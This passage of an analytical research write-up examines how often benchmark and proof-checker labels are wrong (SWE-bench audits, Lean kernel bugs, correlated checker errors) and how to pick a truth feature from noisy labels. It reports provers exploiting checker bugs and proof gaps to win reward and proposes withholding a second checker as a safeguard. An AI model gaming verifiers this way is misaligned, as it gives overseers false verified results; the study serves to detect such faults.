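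One of the undecided patches addresses a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Users could not save certain figures because a figure's canvas, an object attached to it, can't be saved. The model's patch discards the canvas, so it is missing when someone reloads the figure, while with the human fix it is still there. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas after reloading, so more tests would not settle whether the model's patch is right, and it should go unlabeled.

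The table shows how the three systems' scores changed. The last column is too strict because it counts every difference in behaviour as a fault.

| System | Original score | After running all the developers' tests | After removing every patch that behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

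The three systems stayed in the same order, although LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2 in the last column. A second study found that rankings are less stable when many systems have similar scores.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the human fix and on accepted patches from the public leaderboards. When the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, and the extra tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in either of its two inputs. The original test only covered points where both values were missing, so it accepted a patch that failed when just one was missing.

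They also found a bug in the program that reads the test results. The program read each test's name and result from a single line of the log, so when an entry ran over two lines, it could record a comment as the test's name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting them exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches.

Together, the extra tests and the repaired program rejected 169 patches from 45 systems, fewer than four per system on average. Each patch changes a system's score by only 0.2 percentage points, but 11 of the 45 systems changed rank. Amazon's coding agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but it lost seven patches to devlo's three, which left them tied at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, Yu and colleagues found 176 wrong patches, and 18 of 44 systems changed rank.

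A later project, *SWE-ABS* (2026), searched harder for weak tests. It generates plausible but wrong patches and then writes tests that reject them, according to Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). *SWE-ABS* reports that these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, or 19.8%. All of the top 30 systems changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth place.

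Some of this increase could come from new tests that reject correct patches, since a test based on the human fix can require arbitrary details of that fix. *SWE-ABS* found 53 tasks where its tests fitted the human fix too closely, and corrected them before reporting the final figures. The result is still consistent with the earlier *SWE-Bench+* (2024), which checked one system's accepted patches on Verified and classed 12.5% as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete.

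### Patches that maintainers would not merge

The research organisation METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who look after the code of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers did not know which patches came from a model. They had to decide whether they would merge each patch, meaning add it to the project's official code, and give their main reason if they would not.

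Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. For the adjustment, METR had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate received an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores.

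The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example too long or out of line with the project's standards. A label for whether a program works is wrong in the first two cases but not in the third, so the rejections do not mean that half of the "correct" labels are wrong.

Both kinds of rejection were common enough to affect the comparison between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue required. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by replacing patches that failed the tests with patches whose only fault was poor code. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. Because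 other rejections were only for poor code, the figure of one half is better read as a rough ceiling on wrong behaviour than as an estimate of it.

METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores. So objections to final details can't fully explain the gap, although a patch that needed extensive tidying could also fall short of 80%.

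The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The study is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

### How OpenAI found tests that reject correct patches

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI had reported a far worse result two weeks before the study appeared.

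OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In one of them, a user wanted pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, to show the types that programmers had declared in its diagrams. The human fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the test file fails to load and the patch counts as wrong.

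In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the task description left out. For example, one human pull request fixed three issues with a SymPy function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

### Why 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks, which are 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct patches are one of the main reasons a strong model would keep failing, so this group was bound to contain an unusually large share of faulty tests. The same thing happened with the formal statements that a prover could not prove, most of which turned out to be mistranslated.

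The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The overall rate could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, have since examined all 500 tasks. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task's tests as too strict only if both models predicted that some correct fix would fail, which happened for 117 tasks (23%).

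The flags were concentrated among tasks that systems had failed to solve, the kind OpenAI had examined. They covered 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. Checking only the unsolved tasks would therefore give a flag rate almost four times the rate for the whole benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the flags' reliability on tasks whose status was already known from human review or earlier results. The two models flagged 89% of the tasks known to be too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. However, the tasks known to be fine were all ones that nearly every top system solves. False alarms may be more common on hard tasks, where a model judge could mistake a difficult requirement for an unfair one.

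A faulty test can still accept some correct patches, so the share of faulty tasks is also not a false reject rate. The top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average. To see how many patches the strict tests had wrongly rejected, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, then ran the loosened tests on 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 systems and raise scores by up to 12 points.

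Some of those patches are probably wrong, since looser tests also let more faults through. When Claude had to loosen the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the strict tests rejected many correct patches, but 61% is probably an overestimate.

This is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' finding of one case in 27. Their sample was small and not random, and on its own it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. They also counted a rejected patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it. That excludes patches that worked but were badly written, even though labeling such a patch "wrong" is a false reject.

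Strict tests also favour models that have memorised the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. On such tasks, a candidate truth feature that tracked how closely a patch resembled the published fix could match the labels better than one that tracked whether the patch worked.

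### Four counts of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew the advice after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that audit to 8 July 2026.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27% of the 731. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

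This percentage covers the whole public set, unlike the one from February. It may be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter got no closer review. "Broken" also includes tests that are too weak, so the percentage is not a rate of false rejects. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

OpenAI ran both audits, and its own models compete on these benchmarks. It published the second audit in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore has a reason to blame the tests for its models' failures, but others have reached similar results. Aggarwal and Hu applied their method to SWE-bench Pro and flagged 35% of the public tasks as too strict.

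Scale AI had the opposite incentive because the benchmark was its own, yet its review found even more to correct. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that AI agents had flagged, before a final pass over the whole set. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

| Review of the 731 public tasks | Tasks | Share | What it counts |
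|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% | Tests too strict or too weak, unclear or misleading descriptions |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | 249 | 34% | The same |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 | 35% | Tests too strict |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | 66% | Every task repaired or discarded |

The 66% is not a share of wrong labels. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or the environment, and many of the repairs only limited which tests the software ran. Some of these faults caused false rejects. In 16 of the discarded tasks, for example, the list of required tests named an entire file, so any unrelated failure in that file made a correct patch count as wrong.

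In 156 tasks (21%), the tests required something that the instructions omitted or contradicted. This group is the closest match to OpenAI's complaint about strict tests. In one of these tasks, the instructions were to use the name of an application's folder. Two AI systems did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". Only 34 tasks had tests that were too weak. In one of them, a patch could pass even if its storage function stored nothing.

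Dan and colleagues checked their repairs with a method that directly detects tests that are too strict. After they changed a task's instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. They kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests. A pipeline could use the same check on the few tasks that decide between two candidate truth features, but only if a person can solve them.

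## How often labels are wrong, and in which direction

Of the seven cases, only the contest tests have measured rates for both false accepts and false rejects. Most of the other figures count faulty statements, faulty tasks or wrong answers among the accepted ones, and there is no rate for kernel bugs. In the table, "accident" means that someone runs into the fault during ordinary work, and "search" means that a person or a program finds it by hunting for bugs or trying many submissions.

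| Case | Where the fault lies | Direction | Best available figure | Accident or search | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of False in Rocq | Kernel | False accepts | No rate; seven proofs in 72 hours of searching | Search | Rechecking stored proofs after a fix |
| Collatz disproof in Lean | Kernel, plus a different bug in the second checker | False accepts | No rate; one known proof | Search | An up-to-date second checker, or a verified one |
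| Gaps, added axioms, compiled code | Mostly software around the kernel | False accepts | 19 of 44 accepted proofs for one prover on PutnamBench, none for two other provers | Search, through training by reward | An axiom listing, if a missing listing counts as a failure |
| Statements in benchmarks | Translation into Lean | Both | Errors in about 40% of miniF2F's 488 statements | Accident | Reading the statement, looking for counterexamples |
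| Statements of open problems | Original wording or translation | Both | At least 14 of 100 audited statements, none of them open problems | Accident | Expert reading, test theorems, attempts to prove and disprove |
| Contest tests | Missing or invalid tests | Both | 9.1% of wrong programs accepted and 10.6% of right ones rejected, on about 11 million programs | Accident, and more often with many attempts | Tests aimed at one program |
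| SWE-bench Verified | Tests written for one particular fix | Both | About 11% of 877 accepted patches wrong; 23% of 500 tasks flagged as too strict | Accident | Comparison with the human fix, or a new solution by an engineer |

The figures have different denominators, so they can't be ranked. Many faulty formal statements still lead to the right verdict, so errors in 40% of the statements do not mean that 40% of the labels are wrong.

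How often kernel bugs cause wrong labels depends on who writes the proofs. Among proofs that people wrote in good faith for maintained libraries, the share of invalid ones is probably close to zero. Among proofs written by a program that has learned to use a bug, it could be close to 100%. The number of undiscovered bugs is unknown. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a proof of False that several versions of Lean's official kernel accepted, including 4.33.0, which had just fixed five other soundness bugs. The developers have since fixed this bug, and the independent checker nanoda rejects the proof.

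The arena runs 36 Lean checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The results can't be used to estimate how often checkers accept invalid proofs in general, because contributors chose these proofs to test particular rules and expose particular faults. The official kernel now rejects all 97, which shows that the known faults are gone but not how many unknown ones remain.

The record of kernel errors is probably also biased towards false accepts. Honest users report a kernel that rejects their valid proofs, but nobody complains when it wrongly accepts one. Still, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean rejected 7 of 150 valid test proofs.

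### The share of accepted answers that are wrong

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of submissions that are right, a the false accept rate, and s the share of right submissions that the checker accepts. Out of N submissions, pN are right and the checker accepts psN of these. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and it accepts (1 − p)aN of those. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

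(1 − p)a / ((1 − p)a + ps).

The table applies this to two invented checkers that accept every right answer, and to the contest tests with the measured rates.

| Share of submissions that are right | a = 0.1%, s = 100% | a = 2%, s = 100% | Contest tests: a = 9.1%, s = 89.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 1% | 9% | 66% | 91% |

A checker that accepts only 2% of wrong answers is reliable when half of the answers are right. But when only 1% are right, two-thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong, because there are 99 wrong answers for each right one. To keep that share down to 5%, it would have to accept only about 0.05% of wrong answers.

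"Correct" labels are least reliable on the questions that are hardest for the model producing the answers, whether or not people find them hard.

The formula treats a and s as fixed, but both can change with the difficulty of the task. In SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests were most common among the tasks that no top system had solved. Suppose 5% of answers are right and a checker accepts 2% of the wrong ones. If it accepts every right answer, 28% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it accepts only 10% of the right answers, that share rises to 79%. False rejects therefore make the "correct" labels less reliable too, because they remove right answers from the accepted set.

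### Trying again until the checker accepts

Developers often let a model try a problem repeatedly until a checker accepts an answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this practice when the checker is imperfect. On a single question, more attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts an answer, but they do not change the chance that an accepted answer is right, because each attempt is a new draw with the same odds.

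Across many questions, labels on later attempts are wrong more often. The language model finishes the easy questions quickly, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones, where fewer of the answers are right. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this, with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets 87% of its attempts on these right. The rest are hard, and it gets 13% of its attempts on those right. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. The table is calculated from these figures.

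| Attempt | Chance that a task still unsolved is hard | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

From the third attempt on, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even when computing costs nothing.

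Their experiment led to a similar conclusion. They drew 200 programs per task from several models, and counted an accepted program as correct only if it also passed the much larger HumanEval+ test suite. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many attempts they had.

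A weaker model gets fewer programs right, so a larger share of its accepted programs is wrong even if the tests catch its mistakes just as often. The formula therefore predicts the pattern that Stroebl and colleagues observed. They speculate that it arises because weaker models understand the tasks less well, which may also be true. Among accepted programs, they found that the wrong ones followed instructions about naming and comments less well than the right ones, which might help an auditor decide what to check first.

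Their analysis assumes that the tests never reject a right program. They left out 14 tasks from HumanEval and 29 from MBPP, a second benchmark of simple programs, because a program passed the larger test suite but failed the original tests. They argue that false rejects matter less in general, because the model can keep trying until a right answer gets through. They acknowledge that a checker might reject every right answer, but didn't know whether this happens in practice. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes close, because its tests fail any patch that lacks a function with a name the task never mentions. More attempts at that task do little except increase the chance of accepting a wrong patch.

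They also class proof checkers as "oracles" that never accept a wrong answer, citing the first DeepSeek-Prover as one example. Its successor, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, produced the proofs with hidden gaps. In Vamshi and Yang's re-audit of its PutnamBench proofs, a larger share of accepted proofs was invalid with 128 independent attempts per problem than with 32. One would expect this if the extra attempts went mostly to harder problems, but the counts are too small to establish the trend, and the share hardly changed with guided search.

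With a proof checker, the label usually applies to a statement rather than a single proof, and some of the statements are false. No proof of a false statement can be right, so p is zero and every accepted proof is wrong. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly accepted, then after 10,000 independent attempts there is a 63% chance that at least one has been accepted and the false statement has been labeled "true". A checker can therefore have a tiny false accept rate per proof but a large one per statement.

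### Why two checkers fail together

An obvious remedy is to require two checkers to agree. If each accepts 1% of wrong submissions, the share that both accept is 1% multiplied by the chance that the second accepts a wrong submission the first has accepted. If their errors are independent, that chance is also 1%, so both accept only 0.01% of wrong submissions. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the chance is 100% and the second checker adds nothing.

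The two checkers' errors can be correlated even if neither author copied from the other, because some wrong submissions are harder to judge than others. Suppose that 10% of wrong submissions are tricky, and that each checker independently accepts 10% of those and none of the others. Each checker then has a false accept rate of 1%. Both accept 1% of the tricky submissions, or 0.1% of all wrong submissions, which is ten times the 0.01% you would get by multiplying their false accept rates. In general, if q is the chance that a checker accepts a particular wrong submission, and is the same for both checkers, the rate at which both accept is the square of the average q plus the variance of q. The variance is zero only if every wrong submission is equally hard to judge.

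Engineers of safety-critical systems faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce. The method remained niche because it was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with it now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

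The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

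Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when only about 126 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. In a million tests, program 25 failed 97 times and program 3 failed 2,297 times. Chance alone would have given them 0.2 shared failures, but they had 94, so program 3 could have caught only three of program 25's failures. Program 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same test as any of the nine programs from the other university, so it could have caught all of their failures.

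Many of the shared faults were natural mistakes. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers checked whether the angle at one point was 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had tested. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

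Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs. The programmers were students, most with little professional experience, and the longest program had only about 1,000 lines. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of describing it inaccurately. The result is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it doesn't justify applying the factor of ten to proof checkers.

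Similarly, in the Lean Kernel Arena's table of 28 November 2026, nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, and six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof. Some of the six appear to be variants of one another, so having different names is not enough reason to count checkers as independent.

In principle, testing two checkers together could replace the assumption with a measurement. To be 95% confident that both accept the same invalid submission less than 0.01% of the time, someone would need to test about 30,000 invalid submissions and find none that both accept. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at the far lower failure rates that life-critical software requires. Proof checkers are easier to test than aircraft software because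 a computer can generate and check many proofs, but such a test only covers mistakes like those in the sample.

### A proof selected because both checkers accept it

Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random. A prover rewarded for acceptance does not submit random proofs, so even a correctly measured joint error rate may be a poor guide to the error rate on its proofs. Suppose two checkers are independent and 0.01% of random invalid proofs pass both. A search that tries a million random invalid proofs would still find about 100 that pass both.

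A search that learns from its attempts can get a false proof past both checkers far more often than the product of their two small error rates would suggest. The false Collatz disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, so the checkers didn't need to share code or a misunderstanding. Once somebody knows both bugs, a proof built to exploit them has a close to 100% chance of passing both checkers.

It is uncertain how many provers will learn to do this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, because only one of the three provers in the 2026 re-audit used the exploit being checked for.

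One precaution is to give the prover only the first checker's verdicts. Training then rewards it for passing that checker alone, and a proof that passes through a bug can get past the second checker only by luck or through a shared fault. This protection is lost if the prover receives the combined result of both checkers, because the search can then favor proofs that pass both. Holding the second checker back takes no extra work, but the protection weakens each time researchers use its verdicts to choose the next prover or decide which proofs to revise.

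## Choosing a truth feature when label errors are random

Researchers can still identify the right truth feature with a checker that is sometimes wrong, if its errors are random and they have enough labels. They can count how many labels each candidate feature agrees with and pick the one with the highest count, rather than discarding a candidate as soon as it contradicts one label.

Suppose K candidates each answer "true" or "false" to every question, and one of them is always right. Label errors are random if each label is wrong with the same probability η, regardless of the other labels and the candidates' answers.

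### Why only disagreements count

Suppose candidates A and B disagree on 30 of 1,000 questions. Each label on the other 970 matches both candidates or neither, so it doesn't affect which candidate matches more labels. If A tracks truth, each right label on the 30 questions matches A and each wrong one matches B, so B matches more labels than A only if more than half of those 30 are wrong.

The η that matters is therefore the label error rate on the disagreement questions.

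### How many labels are enough

With n labels on disagreement questions, the expected share of wrong ones is η. A rival can catch up with truth only if the actual share reaches one half, which means that it exceeds its expected value by at least 1/2 − η. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability of this to

e^(−2n(1/2 − η)²) = e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2).

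Truth has K − 1 rivals, and the probability that at least one of them catches up is at most K − 1 times as large. If δ is the risk of a wrong choice that researchers are willing to accept, they need (K − 1)·e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2) ≤ δ. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2 ln((K − 1)/δ) / (1 − 2η)².

This is the number of labels needed on questions where truth disagrees with each rival. One question can count towards several rivals at once.

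The table applies the formula to five candidates and a 1% risk. The last column uses the exact binomial probability that a majority of the labels are wrong, instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

| Label error rate η | Labels needed by the formula | Labels needed by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 5 |
| 10% | 19 | 9 |
| 20% | 34 | 19 |
| 30% | 75 | 45 |
| 40% | 300 | 193 |

The formula gives enough labels, but more than necessary. At an error rate of 10%, a rival fits nine labels better than truth does only if at least five of them are wrong, and the probability of that is about 0.09%. For four rivals the risk is at most 0.36%, below the permitted 1%. Seven labels would be just too few, with a risk of up to 1.09%.

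The number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches 50%, where labels carry no information. Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the formula's result by nine. The number of candidates matters much less because the formula uses its logarithm. At an error rate of 10%, going from five candidates to 1,000 raises the result only from 19 labels to 36. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list of truth-like features to be long, but by this calculation a long list is manageable if it includes truth.

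The calculation requires independent label errors. Running the same checker on the same proof again gives the same verdict, so repeated runs add no information. If ten labels depend on one faulty definition, they tend to be wrong together, and in the worst case they provide no more information than one label.

### Choosing the questions

If researchers draw questions at random, most of the labels may fall on questions where the two candidates agree, which don't help to choose between them. When the candidates differ on a share d of the questions, getting n labels on disagreement questions takes about n/d labels in total. For d = 3% and an error rate of 10%, the exact calculation gives nine labels on disagreement questions, or 300 in total, and the formula gives 19, or about 630 in total. A sample of 300 questions contains nine disagreements only on average. Almost half of such samples would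 contain fewer, and a 95% chance of at least nine takes about 480 questions.

Researchers can reduce the number of labels they need by first running all the candidates on unlabelled questions, then getting labels only for the questions on which the candidates disagree. In the example, this cuts the number of labels from 300 to nine. Running the candidates takes little extra computation, even on thousands of questions, because each one is a readout of activations that the model computes anyway. The saving matters most when each label needs a long proof search or an expert to vet the formal statement.

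With five candidates, the most useful questions split them two against three. There are ten such splits, and each separates six of the ten possible pairs. Two questions for each split, 20 in all, would give every pair 12 disagreement questions, more than the nine required at an error rate of 10%. This works without knowing in advance which candidate is truth, but depending on the candidates, questions may not exist for all ten splits.

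The idea comes from active learning, the study of how to choose which examples to label. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the "region of disagreement" as the set of examples on which at least two of the remaining classifiers differ, and describes algorithms that request labels only for those examples. A related method from 1992, query by committee, has several classifiers vote on each example and requests labels based on how much they disagree. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) adapts such methods to choosing among already trained classifiers, which is closer to choosing among candidate truth features.

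Experiments suggest that labelling effort can be reduced in practice, though by less than in the example. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested a method that uses agreement and disagreement among classifiers to decide what to label next. On a collection of 26 tasks, it reduced the labelling effort needed to find the best classifier by more than 70% compared with the previous best method.

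Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, studied a problem more like the confusion between truth and Alice's opinion. A classifier trained on red squares and blue circles could have learned colour or shape, and only an example such as a blue square can show which. Pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels when they requested labels on the examples they were least certain about, because they tended to pick examples that separated the possible tasks. Both results concern the number of labels, and neither shows how well the methods work when some labels are wrong.

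Choosing questions this way could raise the label error rate, because candidates may disagree mostly on hard or unusual questions, where checkers may also err more often. An η measured on a random sample would then be too low to use in the formula.

### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed the same selection rule for a general learning problem. A learner has a list of N possible rules, one of which is correct, and sees random examples whose labels are each wrong with probability η. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from inspections that sometimes miss contraband or wrongly incriminate an ordinary traveller. They proved that it is enough to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, as long as η is below one half.

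Their sample size depends on a tolerance ε, the share of cases on which the chosen rule may differ from the correct one. For an error rate of at most η, their proof gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

With five rules, a tolerance of 3%, an error rate of 10% and a 1% risk, this comes to about 24,000 random examples, far more than the 630 calculated above. Their proof compares each rule's number of disagreements with the number expected for that rule over all the examples, so it allows for chance variation even on examples where two rules agree. That variation cancels in a direct comparison of the rules. Angluin and Laird note that Laird had already found a better bound, which depends on 1/ε instead of 1/ε², just as n/d depends on 1/d.

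A short list of candidates reduces both the labels and the computation needed. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends Laird's result to infinite collections of rules. It replaces the logarithm of N with the collection's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers its rules can produce. For all possible linear probes on one layer, the VC dimension is roughly the number of activations, often several thousand. Searching through every direction would therefore take far more labels than choosing among five or even 1,000 listed ones. A list also avoids a problem that Angluin and Laird identified, which is that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible when there are too many rules to check one by one.

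Angluin and Laird also showed that the learner does not need to know the error rate, η. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of η, and every other rule is expected to disagree at least as often. If the list includes the correct rule, the lowest disagreement rate on it is therefore an estimate of η.

These results depend on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird give an example in which fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall, but 60% are wrong on the cases where two rules differ, so the wrong rule matches more labels than the right one. If an adversary can replace a share of the examples at will, the tolerable share falls from just under 50% to ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the error tolerance. For a tolerance of 3%, that is 2.9%.

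### Unequal error rates

Checkers often accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates. Let a be the share of false statements labeled "true", and r the share of true statements labeled "false". On the disagreement questions, η is then the average of a and r, weighted by the number of those questions whose answer is "false" and the number whose answer is "true".

When the two rates are similar, the weights hardly affect η. The contest tests that wrongly accepted 9.1% of programs and wrongly rejected 10.6% have an η of about 10% for any mix of questions, so the formula still gives 19 labels.

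Simple counting can fail when a and r are far apart. Suppose a = 60%, r = 2%, and truth and its rival disagree only on false statements. The truth feature gives "false" for all of these, but 60% of their labels are "true", so the rival will probably match more labels. The labels are still informative, because a "false" label is almost always right.

The remedy is to give the two labels different weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a correction of this kind for training. The correction changes the value of a checker's acceptance from 1 to (1 − a)/(1 − a − r), and the value of its rejection from 0 to −a/(1 − a − r). If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 20% of right ones (r), the values are about 1.29 and −0.14. A right answer then scores 1 on average and a wrong answer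 0, as with a perfect checker.

For two candidates, the correction amounts to counting each "true" label as 1 − a + r votes and each "false" label as 1 + a − r votes. If a and r are equal, every label counts as one vote. In the example, a "true" label counts as 0.42 votes and a "false" label as 1.58. Ten disagreement questions would produce, on average, six wrong "true" labels, which give the rival 2.52 votes, and four correct "false" labels, which give truth 6.32 votes.

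With these weights, truth gains an average of 1 − a − r votes over its rival per disagreement question, whatever the mix of true and false statements. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n ≥ 2 ln((K − 1)/δ) / (1 − a − r)²,

or 83 labels for the checker in the example. The method works only if a + r is below 100% and somebody has estimated both rates. The false accept rate is often the harder one to estimate.

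### When the best candidate is sometimes wrong

Suppose a candidate probe answers a share e of the questions incorrectly. If label errors are random, it will disagree with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the labels, according to the lecture notes *Learning with Classification Noise*. Random errors therefore keep the candidates in the right order but narrow the gaps between them. With an η of 20%, candidates that are wrong on 5% and 10% of the questions disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels, so a gap of five percentage points shrinks to three.

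The sample size depends on how often the best candidate is right when it disagrees with a rival. If that share is q, the formula becomes

n ≥ 2 ln((K − 1)/δ) / ((2q − 1)²(1 − 2η)²).

With five candidates, a 10% error rate and a 1% risk, the number of labels needed rises from 19 to 30 when q is 90%, to 53 when it is 80%, and to 469 when it is 60%. At 60% the two candidates are nearly equally good, so choosing the wrong one does less harm, at least on questions like those in the sample.

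A more serious possibility is that no candidate tracks truth. Researchers who apply the rule will still get a winner, but they can sometimes tell that something is wrong. If an audit estimates the label error rate at 10% and the winner disagrees with 30% of a random sample of labels, the relation in the lecture notes implies that the winner is wrong on about a quarter of the questions. Either the list lacks a good truth feature or the audit underestimated the label error rate.

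The formula also assumes that the labels' errors are unrelated to the candidate's mistakes. If the labels and the candidate tend to be wrong on the same kind of question, the formula no longer holds.

### Evidence from training with noisy checkers

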